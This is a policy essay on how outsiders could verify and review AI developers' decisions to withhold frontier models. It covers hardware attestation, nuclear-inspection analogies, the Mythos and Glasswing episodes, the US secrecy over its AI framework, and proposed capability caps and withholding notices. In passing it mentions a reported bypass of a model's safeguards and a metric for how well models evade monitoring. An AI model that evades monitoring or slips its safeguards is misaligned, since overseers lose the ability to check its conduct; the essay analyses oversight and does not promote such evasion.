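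If everything matches, the auditor has good evidence that a genuine chip launched the approved software, and hasn't had to see the software's secrets. In a pilot with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute has tried a related technique that keeps both the model and the test private.

The auditor has to trust the chip maker instead of the developer. Baker and colleagues doubt that current chips deserve much trust. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's security features of this kind. Companies often can't repair such flaws after manufacture, and replacing just 4 million AI chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

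Even if the chips worked perfectly, signatures from 10,000 of them would not show what another chip is running. Zero-knowledge proofs that a certain model produced an answer have the same limit. To show that no chip is running a secret model, an inspector would need a complete list of chips, and every chip would have to sign for all its work, with no way to skip or delete a signature. Baker and colleagues outline such a system, but nobody has built it.

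| Check | Who signs what | What a dishonest developer could leave out | Most useful for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access records | The auditor signs a statement about the developer's logs | Copies of the model that keep no log | Unauthorised users and misuse by partners |
| Compute accounts | The developer signs a list of jobs; the inspector signs the measured total | Unlisted data centres, rented chips, work within the margin of error | Secret training of a new model |
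| Hardware attestation | The chip signs a hash of its software | Any chip that the auditor doesn't question | Confirming which software ran on known chips |

### What nuclear inspectors can count

Baker and colleagues based their approach partly on that of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that countries' declarations about nuclear material are correct and complete. Inspectors measure the material, seal containers and install cameras. The agency treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb, so if a plant received 100 kilograms and can show only 92, the missing material could be enough to make one.

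Completeness has been the harder part there too. Before 1991, inspectors regularly visited the sites that Iraq had declared, while Iraq was secretly trying to enrich uranium elsewhere. The inspectors learned the extent of this effort only after Iraq lost the Gulf War. According to Baker and colleagues, the agency has often learned of violations from national intelligence services rather than finding them itself.

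Inspectors may also need to confirm that an object is a real warhead without learning its design. Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a way to do this in *Nature* in 2014. The inspector has one warhead known to be genuine, perhaps after picking it at random from a missile on duty, and a second that the host country says is the same. A machine fires neutrons at each, and detectors on the far side count how many pass through.

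The raw counts would reveal the warhead's design, so the host secretly loads each detector with a starting count. Suppose 300 neutrons pass through a genuine warhead at one point. The host loads that detector with 700, and it ends at 1,000. The host chooses every starting count so that a genuine warhead gives 1,000 at each detector, apart from random variation, so the inspector learns nothing about what is inside. A fake that let 450 neutrons through at that point would give 1,150.

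The host could try to hide the fake by loading 550. But the inspector decides at random which set of detectors goes behind which warhead, so half the time the detectors loaded with 550 would end up behind the genuine warhead and show 850. After ten rounds, a cheating host would have less than one chance in a thousand of escaping detection.

Recognising a known piece of software is easier than recognising a model, because a hash shows whether two files are identical. A little extra training changes a model's hash but barely changes its abilities, so a disguised copy would not match the original's hash.

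The biggest problem with the comparison to nuclear inspection is that models can be copied. A thief who copies a model leaves the original in place, so an inventory wouldn't reveal the theft as it could with plutonium. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, fits on a portable drive. Watching a company delete a model also proves less than watching a country dismantle a warhead, because the company may have a backup. This is why the proposals for AI rely on counting chips, which nobody can copy. But counting a developer's chips can't detect a stolen model, because the thief would run it on other chips.

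### Laws on internal use

*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) finds that most legal duties begin when a company releases a model to outsiders, so a company that withholds one has less to report. Three sets of rules go somewhat further.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to assess the risk of catastrophe from internal use of their models. They must send summaries of these assessments to the state's emergency office every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose. The public doesn't see the summaries. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and the maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is less than 20 minutes of Anthropic's revenue at its April rate.

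SB 53 also requires developers to report certain safety incidents, usually within 15 days. But developers have to report unauthorised access to a model's weights only if someone dies or is injured as a result. The forum group's use of Mythos Preview apparently involved neither stolen weights nor injuries, so the law would not have required Anthropic to report it.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, and it is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. Charnock and colleagues list it with SB 53 among the laws that require private reports to regulators. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, so neither law is certain to last.

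Developers that sign the European Union's voluntary code of practice agree to tell regulators how they use a model, including any use in developing or evaluating other models. The underlying law mainly covers models that companies put on the European market, so it may not apply to one that a company keeps entirely to itself.

Charnock and colleagues note that neither SB 53 nor the European code specifies what a company should reveal about internal use, or what it should make public. They propose that companies state roughly how many employees can use an internal model and how senior they are, how much of the computing power for running models internally goes to such models, as a share of the total, and how long the models work without human direction. Companies could give the more sensitive details to auditors or regulators privately. An auditor could check the reported number of employees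 against the access records.

The rules also protect some whistleblowers. SB 53 forbids developers from punishing employees who work on critical safety risks for reporting a serious danger to the authorities or to certain people inside the company. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel. This protection doesn't extend to contractors, or to employees who talk to reporters. The RAISE Act, as Hochul signed it, had no whistleblower section. The European Union's general whistleblower law was due to cover breaches of its AI rules from August 2026.

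### Would somebody have talked?

Staff can reveal things that a company leaves out of its logs and declarations. People often go further and argue that a big secret can't exist, because somebody would have talked. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, tried to calculate how likely that is:

*L* = 1 − exp(−*t*(1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ))

Here *N* is the number of insiders who know the secret, *p* is the chance that a given insider exposes it in a given year, *t* is the number of years, and *L* is the chance that the secret has come out by the end of that time. The term (1 − *p*)ᴺ is the chance that everyone stays quiet for a year. With *p* = 0.000004 and 1,000 insiders, the chance of exposure is about 0.4% a year and about 2% over five years.

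Grimes took this value of *p* from the NSA's PRISM surveillance programme, which Edward Snowden exposed after about six years. He assumed that all 30,000 of the agency's staff knew about it, to err in the conspirators' favour. His other cases were the Tuskegee study, in which US health officials left black men with syphilis untreated, and a scandal over unsound forensic evidence at the FBI. The FBI case gives a value of *p* about 60 times higher, which raises the five-year result from 2% to 66%. The formula is therefore of little use without a good estimate of *p*.

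In *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, Hagen (2022) doubts that such an estimate is possible. All three cases are secrets that came out, and nobody can count the ones that didn't. Far fewer than 30,000 people probably knew about PRISM. If the number was 1,000, then *p* was 30 times higher and the five-year result is 44%. Hagen also rejects the assumption that a single leak is enough. Several people had spoken up about the NSA's surveillance, to little effect, before Snowden came forward with documents.

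The mathematics also has faults. Skepchick's *No, Scientists Didn’t Disprove Conspiracy Theories with Math* repeats a critic's complaint that Grimes made a basic error. In one of Grimes's examples, the chance that a secret has come out rises to 38% after 29 years and then falls as the conspirators die. This is impossible, because a secret can't become secret again once it has come out. Grimes (2021), *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, avoids the error by adding up the risk over time. The correction makes no difference when the number of insiders stays the same, as in the example with 1,000 people.

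AI companies appear to leak far more than Grimes's figure suggests. *Fortune* learned of Mythos before Anthropic announced it, because Anthropic had left details in a publicly accessible database. The *Wall Street Journal* reported OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra before the company did, and Axios found more than two dozen sources for its November report on unreleased models. This is probably partly because an employee who reveals an AI company's plans risks being fired or sued, while someone who reveals classified information risks prison. AI staff also often move between rival firms, many have strong views about safety, and reporters compete for what they know.

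Suppose a company with 5,000 employees has one serious leak a year. Then *p* is about 0.0002, 50 times the PRISM figure, and the chance that a secret shared by 1,000 people comes out within five years rises to 60%. This is only an illustration, and it has the flaw Hagen found in Grimes's work, because nobody knows how many secrets AI companies have kept.

Even at this higher rate, 50 people could keep a secret for a year with only a 1% chance of exposure, so a year of silence is very weak evidence that a small team isn't using an undeclared model. Training a leading model has usually involved more people. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. But they note that the number could fall if AI takes over more of the work, which would make staff a weaker check.

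A lack of reports from employees would be more informative if inspectors asked them directly. Baker and colleagues suggest that a company regularly send its relevant employees to an office controlled by the inspector. Every visit would last the same amount of time, so the company couldn't tell who had reported something. Employees could compare the company's declarations with what they knew of their own work, and an engineer might notice a missing project even without knowing why it was missing. The inspector could pay for reports, but only after confirming them, to discourage false ones. A company could still defeat the scheme by confining the secret to a few loyal people willing to lie.

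## Who decides, who reviews and when withholding ends

An inspector might interview the staff, account for the chips and find that a company has told the truth about its dangerous model. A hospital that can't use the model to check its own systems could accept these findings and still object. It might ask who put other organisations ahead of it, what rule they followed, and where it could appeal.

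Norman Daniels, a philosopher, and James Sabin, a psychiatrist, considered a similar complaint in the 1990s, when American health insurers were refusing to pay for some expensive treatments. Reasonable people disagree about who should get scarce care, so Daniels and Sabin proposed conditions for a fair refusal instead of a formula for the right answer. Even a medically correct refusal can be unfair if it doesn't meet these conditions. The insurer should publish its decision and its reasons, and patients should be able to recognise those reasons as relevant even if they disagree. Patients should be able to appeal, and the insurer should revise its decision when new evidence turns up. Finally, someone should make sure the insurer does all this.

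An AI company can fairly refuse to sell most products because they are its property and nobody has a right to buy them. That reason is weaker for a model that finds flaws in everyone's software, because the model affects people who never asked for it, and giving it to some defenders first leaves the others exposed for longer. The company also can't decide whether an American bank or a Brazilian hospital should get access first just by knowing how dangerous the model is.

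The company may have to keep the details of the danger secret, but it can still publish the rule it follows. The political theorist Dennis Thompson argued in a 1999 article on democratic secrecy that citizens who can't see a secret should at least be able to debate the policy under which officials keep it.

### How American secrets expire

Governments have more practice than companies at using rules to end secrecy. Barack Obama's 2009 executive order on classified information, for example, gives every secret an end date and a route of appeal.

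1. The official who classifies a document sets a date or event for its release. If no earlier date seems right, the official chooses ten years, or up to 25 for more sensitive material.

2. Records of permanent historical value lose their classification automatically after 25 years, even if nobody has reviewed them. Agencies can exempt some information for longer, such as the names of informants.

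3. Anyone can ask an agency to review a particular document sooner. The agency normally has a year to answer, and the requester can appeal within the agency.

4. A requester who loses that appeal can go to the Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel. Its members come from the State, Defense and Justice departments, the National Archives, the office of the Director of National Intelligence and the National Security Council staff. An agency that disagrees with the panel has to take the matter to the President.

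The order also forbids officials to classify information in order to hide lawbreaking or mistakes, avoid embarrassment or restrain competition.

By the mid-2010s the panel had released more text in over two-thirds of the documents it had ruled on. This suggests that agencies often misjudge the cases outsiders care enough to pursue, and that a panel of other officials will overrule them. It doesn't mean that two-thirds of all secrets are unjustified, because people appeal the refusals that look weakest. If an agency refused 1,000 requests, 50 requesters appealed and the panel sided with 35 of them, it would have overturned 70% of the appealed refusals but only 3.5% of all refusals.

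The panel is also very slow. The National Security Archive, a private research group, spent more than a decade seeking a 1990 report on how a 1983 NATO exercise had alarmed the Soviet Union, and the panel released most of it in 2015. By the end of the 2010s, about a thousand appeals were waiting. People inside the government have also criticized the classification system as a whole. Thomas Kean, who chaired the commission on the September 11 attacks, said that three-quarters of the classified material he read should not have been classified. In 2022 Avril Haines, then Director of National Intelligence, told two senators that the system's failings were harming both national security and democracy.

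A 25-year deadline would be useless for AI models, but who conducts the review matters however short the deadline is. Patent secrecy orders come up for renewal every year and almost never end, and the agency that wanted the order decides whether it is still needed. The appeals panel, by contrast, usually releases at least some of the material in a case. The comparison is rough because the panel sees older, hand-picked cases, but it suggests that frequent reviews achieve little when the reviewer wanted the secrecy in the first place.

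### How the government decides whether to reveal a software flaw

When the NSA finds a software flaw that the maker doesn't know about, it can report the flaw or keep it for breaking into foreign computers. A system called the Vulnerabilities Equities Process governs the choice. Under the charter that the White House published in November 2017, it works like this:

1. The agency that found the flaw submits it to a secretariat, which the NSA runs, and recommends disclosing or keeping it.

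2. The secretariat tells the other agencies within one working day. They have five working days to say whether the flaw matters to them and whether they agree.

3. If they disagree, they have another seven working days to settle it. After that, a board drawn from ten departments and agencies decides, by majority vote if necessary.

4. If the board chooses disclosure, the government normally tells the software's maker within seven working days. If it keeps the flaw, the board reconsiders the decision every year.

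The board weighs how many people use the software and how likely others are to find the flaw against how useful the flaw is to spies and the police. An AI developer whose model finds flaws faces similar considerations, but no equivalent of the Commerce Department takes part in the decision to represent everyone else whose software could be affected.

In 2015 the NSA said it had disclosed more than 91% of the software flaws that went through its internal review. It did not say how long it had used them before disclosing them, and a single undisclosed flaw could matter more than all the others. The agency had reportedly used a Windows flaw called EternalBlue for over five years and told Microsoft only after someone stole it. In May 2017 the WannaCry attack used EternalBlue to lock computers around the world, including many in British hospitals.

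According to a short public report, 39 flaws were disclosed in 2023. The board had considered ten of them in earlier years and presumably kept them secret, so the yearly review does sometimes end the secrecy. But the government did not report how many flaws it was still keeping, so nobody outside can calculate the share released.

Ari Schwartz and Rob Knake, two former White House officials, proposed in 2016 that the Department of Homeland Security run the secretariat instead of the NSA, which has the most to lose from disclosure. Agencies can also avoid the process through their contracts. In 2016 the FBI said it could not submit the method it had bought for opening a terrorist's iPhone, because the purchase did not include the technical details. By contrast, the security researchers Dave Aitel and Matt Tait argued that the process gives up valuable intelligence for little gain in security.

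The government once kept even the rules of this process secret. EFF sued for them in 2014 and got a heavily redacted copy in 2015. The charter that the White House published in 2017 listed who votes and what they consider, but gave no information about any particular flaw.

### Choosing the Glasswing partners

Anthropic chose the partners for Project Glasswing itself. It described them as organisations responsible for critical software, which clearly fits Apple or Microsoft. But it does not appear to have published criteria explaining why one bank got in and another did not, or a way for a rejected organisation to object. The need for speed is a reasonable defence of the first choices, because a few very large companies maintain software that most people use, and an open competition would have taken weeks. It is a weaker defence of the later choices. By November organisations could apply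 through standing programmes instead of waiting for an invitation.

The partners also worked under confidentiality agreements. Tech Brew's *Mythos was built behind closed doors. Now everyone's on notice* reports that the partners had asked for the agreements, and that Anthropic loosened them while the programme still had about 50 members. Partners could then share findings and good practice with security teams at other companies, with regulators and with the public. Around the same time, Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman, wrote that no organisation "should be contractually restricted from warning others" about urgent cyber risks.

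A company naturally wants to keep a flaw in its own product secret until it has fixed it. But much software shares the same components, so a partner that found a flaw in one of them might have had to keep quiet while other users, who had no part in negotiating the agreements, remained exposed. Anthropic's spokeswoman said the company had adapted the terms as the programme matured, and it deserves credit for doing so within weeks. However, outsiders learned of both the old and new terms mainly from the press.

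### How the Mythos restriction ended

Anthropic made general release conditional on its safeguards being strong enough, but did not specify how strong, who would test them or when it would decide. So when Fable 5 came out in June, outsiders could not tell whether Anthropic had met the condition or relaxed it.

As a new part of the June arrangement, Anthropic would keep business customers' data for 30 days to help it manage malicious activity, but not to train models, according to *Behold Mythos!*. The company found it "difficult to say" whether people with undergraduate-level technical knowledge could use Mythos 5 to develop chemical or biological weapons. That uncertainty supports keeping Mythos 5 restricted and putting safeguards on Fable 5, but it also means the public release depended heavily on how well those safeguards worked.

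Anthropic could have set a release condition that others could check. For example, it could have promised to release the model once outside testers had attacked the safeguards for 1,000 hours without finding a general bypass, and once any dangerous help they extracted was no better than what public models already gave. Such a standard would have been useful three days after the launch, when the government acted on Amazon's report of a bypass. Anthropic replied that much weaker models could do the same thing, but nobody had agreed beforehand that this was the right comparison.

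A precise condition for release can turn out to be wrong. In April nobody knew which safeguards would work on a model like this, and a company that had committed to a poor test would have had to change it. It could have announced the change publicly, with the date and the reason, and readers could then have judged whether the company seemed to have learned something or to be impatient to release the model.

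### What the government explained

The US government gave even fewer reasons for its own decisions, beginning with the vague letter that shut off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the decision arbitrary because it was based on no formal test or agreed threshold. Officials had used export-control law for a purpose it was not designed for, and had acted after customers were already relying on the model. The article added that it was hard to tell whether officials were motivated by safety or dislike of Anthropic, since the administration was already at odds with the company. The Brennan Center (2026), a law and policy institute, thought the episode might preview how the administration would regulate AI.

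Two weeks later OpenAI confirmed leaks about its next models. Under pressure from the administration, it would at first offer GPT-5.6 only to a limited number of organisations that the government had vetted, according to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). So the public learned of the government's restriction first from the press and then from the company, not from the officials who had asked for it.

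An executive order issued that June had called for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to advanced models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any mandatory licence, and Just Security argued that the President could not lawfully have created one without authority from Congress. But companies that had seen the government shut down Anthropic's models had a strong reason to volunteer. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the framework "voluntary" in name only.

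On 4 August officials showed the finished framework to selected companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, but would not publish it (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). People briefed on the meetings told Axios that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, excludes open ones, and doesn't clearly define "state of the art" (*Inside Trump's AI framework*, 2026). A developer could therefore read the framework and still be unsure whether it applies to their model.

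Most developers had not read them. Semafor reported industry worries that companies left out of the briefing would not take part because they knew too little about the arrangement. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called it a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". Criticism also came from the left, from the Center for American Progress. According to a *Wall Street Journal* story summarised by Gizmodo, officials also told CAISI, the government's own testing unit, to pause its public reports on models while they carried out the executive order. That removed one of the few ways outsiders could have checked the government's judgement.

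Protect Democracy, a non-profit group, asked for the framework under the Freedom of Information Act and then sued four agencies. TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations* reports the group's complaint that the government had revealed almost nothing about how it selected companies or what legal authority it had. The two sides reached an agreement in September, but the government still declined to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes the index of records that the government sent the group on 30 October. The government withheld all 60 pages in full.

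| Withheld records | Pages | Government's grounds |
|---|---|---|
| The framework, dated 31 July | 7 | National security, a cybersecurity law, internal deliberation and advice |
| A draft executive order from May, which the government cites on its legal authority | 7 | Internal deliberation and advice |
| 28 messages to AI companies naming "trusted partners" cleared for early access | 46 | National security, a cybersecurity law, commercial confidentiality |

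The government's best case for secrecy concerns the partners' names. The people who got into Mythos Preview used a contractor's access, and a list of everyone with early access would show thieves where to try next. But the government could publish the number of partners, their industries and the rule for choosing them without naming anyone. According to its index, it derived the partners from confidential customer lists, which suggests that a developer's existing customers had an advantage. An organisation that wasn't yet a customer would want to know whether it could be considered.

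The framework may contain thresholds that would help an adversary, but the government says it can't separate out a single passage for release, not even one describing who decides and how long they have. The published charter for software flaws makes this hard to believe. The secrecy about legal authority is harder still to defend, because a client can keep a lawyer's advice private and still name the law it is relying on.

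Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, also asks whether the framework stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The UK AI Security Institute produced the best outside evidence on Mythos Preview. If an unpublished American rule barred it from testing the next such model before release, the public would lose this kind of evidence and might never learn why. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports that it is also unclear whether any foreign government could count as a trusted partner.

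### A speed limit that outsiders could follow

In November OpenAI's leaders suggested tying restraint to a published number. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed that developers compare their models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Give the model a passage of *N* tokens it hasn't seen, and let *pᵢ* be the probability it assigned to the token that actually came in position *i*. Then

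perplexity = exp( −(1/*N*) Σ ln *pᵢ* )

A model that gives every correct token a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, as if it were always choosing among four equally likely options. A better model might have a perplexity of 3. The quantity inside the brackets is called the loss, and researchers use loss and perplexity almost interchangeably. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's figures, although they help competitors see where it stands.

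One idea is for developers to agree on common limits and promise not to cross each one until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, took up this idea on 30 November in *People must remain in control of the future*. They wanted limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people, and these limits could loosen as safety methods improve. But as Constantin (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obeyed it, or what would happen to a company that did not. They wrote that society must decide how far AI should exceed human intelligence, and did not propose a way to decide.

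Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed the idea of shared measures and published Anthropic's loss curve, but objected that loss measures only the first stage of training, in which a model learns from text. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the model practises tasks and gets rewards for doing them well. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) gives the figures Kaplan used, with scores from Anthropic's version of a general capability index.

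| OpenAI model | Loss (lower is better) | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

A rule against a loss below 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and let through the more capable o3. Kaplan also argued that a company could make its loss look worse without weakening the model, according to *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a report from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. A limit on the first stage of training would push companies to do more of the second, which Kaplan considers riskier. Anthropic has evidence that flawed reinforcement-learning exercises contributed to some recent incidents.

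A cap could still slow progress. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* estimates that open models with the same perplexity have improved about 52% as fast as the best open models overall, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%. If that held for the leading companies, a cap would at most roughly halve the speed of progress. Ivanov warns that the result may not transfer, especially once a cap gives companies a reason to put all their effort into other methods.

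The number would also be harder for outsiders to interpret than it looks, because companies use different test texts and divide them into tokens differently. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, still thinks the scores are useful for comparing one company's models with each other, and Kaplan likewise compares only the shapes of the two companies' curves. A common limit would require all companies to use the same test. A company could train on a public test text and get a better score than it deserves, so a cap would take effect too early, but the public couldn't repeat a measurement that used a secret text. An outside body could hold the text, publish a hash of it in advance, run the test inside each company and release the text afterwards. Neither company has gone that far, though Kaplan proposed that outside auditors work inside the companies to check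 the figures.

Kaplan would track three more things alongside loss: how capable a model is after all its training, how well it can evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Together, these measures cover far more of the danger than perplexity alone, but they are harder for the public to follow and give a company more ways to argue that it is still within the limits. The capability scores in Kaplan's own comparison also come from an internal Anthropic version of the index.

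Any fixed number also goes out of date. California's SB 53 counts a model as "frontier" only if its developer used more than 10²⁶ operations to train it. Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the state of the art, took less than that. On those figures, some of the world's most capable models fall outside a definition that lawmakers wrote a year earlier to cover them. Tech Policy Press argues more generally that regulators can use such a threshold to choose which models to examine, but not to define which ones are dangerous.

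A capability limit restricts what a company builds, so it would do little to address the hospital's complaint that it can't get access. A company could stay below every limit and still choose its own partners or keep the model for its own staff.

### What a withholding notice would contain

A short public notice could address more of that complaint. Here are seven things it might cover, alongside what Anthropic announced about Mythos Preview in April 2026. Anthropic was then telling the public more than most developers do.

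| Item | What the notice would state | Mythos Preview, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reason | The harm the company fears and why release would add to it | Skilled attacks on software, with examples |
| Scope | Which versions and abilities it is withholding, from whom, and what its own staff may do | No general release; little about limits on staff |
| Access | How many organisations have the model, and the rule for choosing them | Eleven outside launch partners by name, out of about 50 organisations |
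| Evaluator | Who is testing which version, and on what terms | UK AI Security Institute, which published results about a week later on an early version |
| Review date | The day by which the company will decide again | A progress report within 90 days, but no date for reconsidering release |
| Conditions for release | A result that someone else could check | Safeguards that are strong enough |
| Appeal | Who can object, to whom, and how soon they get an answer | None that it made public |

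The company could borrow one more line from the executive order on classified information and promise in the notice that it is not citing safety to avoid embarrassment or restrain competition. The promise would prove nothing when made, but critics could hold the company to it if its internal papers later came out.

How often a decision to withhold is reviewed should depend on how fast the field moves. Downloadable models trail the leading closed ones in hacking skill by only months, so a yearly review could come after secrecy had stopped being useful. A review every 90 days would be more sensible. At each deadline, the company would decide again whether to keep withholding the capability, so the deadline need not force it to release something dangerous, as some people fear. If the danger remains, the company renews the notice and explains why, using a new comparison with what the public can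 already get.

Anthropic's new rules for reporting software flaws already impose a system of this kind on software maintainers. A maintainer who is making progress can ask for a short extension. If a maintainer doesn't answer within 15 days, Anthropic aims to take the matter to an outside coordinator. For a flaw that attackers are already using, the target falls to seven days. A developer could accept similar terms for its own model, with short extensions for stated reasons, an outsider who steps in if the developer stops responding, and a faster timetable in urgent cases.

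Renewing a decision to withhold a model can become a habit, as it has with patent secrecy orders. One remedy is to let the company decide the first two renewals itself, then require it to persuade a panel that sees the evidence in confidence. If the panel no longer found the safety reason convincing, it could publish that conclusion. It would not need the power to force a release. Few companies would accept that power, and using it would be reckless if the panel were wrong. The company might still withhold the model because it was too expensive to run or too valuable to share, but it would have to give that as the reason.

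Appeals would mostly concern access. A hospital group might argue that it runs systems as critical as a bank's, or a university might ask to test the safeguards. Others might object that the company has admitted too many partners, and they should be able to appeal too. The main drawback is delay. The classification panel shows how a backlog can overwhelm a good procedure, and after the H5N1 dispute no agency was willing to run a scheme for sharing the data. A small panel could decide access cases within two weeks, based on a few pages of argument, while existing partners kept working. If thousands of organisations appealed, the panel would have to rule on categories instead of individual cases, which would be faster but cruder.

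Capture is harder to prevent than delay. A panel that the company appoints may come to share its views, and existing partners have a commercial reason to keep newcomers out. A government panel is open to political misuse. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, warns that any regulatory choke point will become "a tool of political power" for a later administration, and the events of June make this a practical concern. It would help to split the seats among people with opposing interests, such as software maintainers, independent researchers, a foreign safety institute and someone from an industry still waiting for access. They would disagree often, and the panel should publish its votes and dissents, as the biosecurity board did with its divided opinion on H5N1.

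When the government orders the withholding, film censorship law offers a model for reviewing the decision. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the US Supreme Court struck down a state's film censorship system because exhibitors could wait too long for a judge's ruling. It held that the censor must carry the burden of proof, that any restraint before a court rules must be brief, and that the ruling must come promptly. How far those protections extend to AI models is unsettled, but a government could adopt them without waiting for a lawsuit. Under those rules, Anthropic would have known in June what it was accused of releasing, and the government would have had to defend its reasons to an outside reviewer.

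If only a voluntary notice led to a review date and a panel, a company could avoid both by keeping its strongest model for internal use and never mentioning it. The duty to give notice would have to begin when staff start to rely on a model the company has decided not to release, and that would probably take a law. Lawmakers could require a public notice, without the dangerous details, alongside the confidential summaries that SB 53 already requires.
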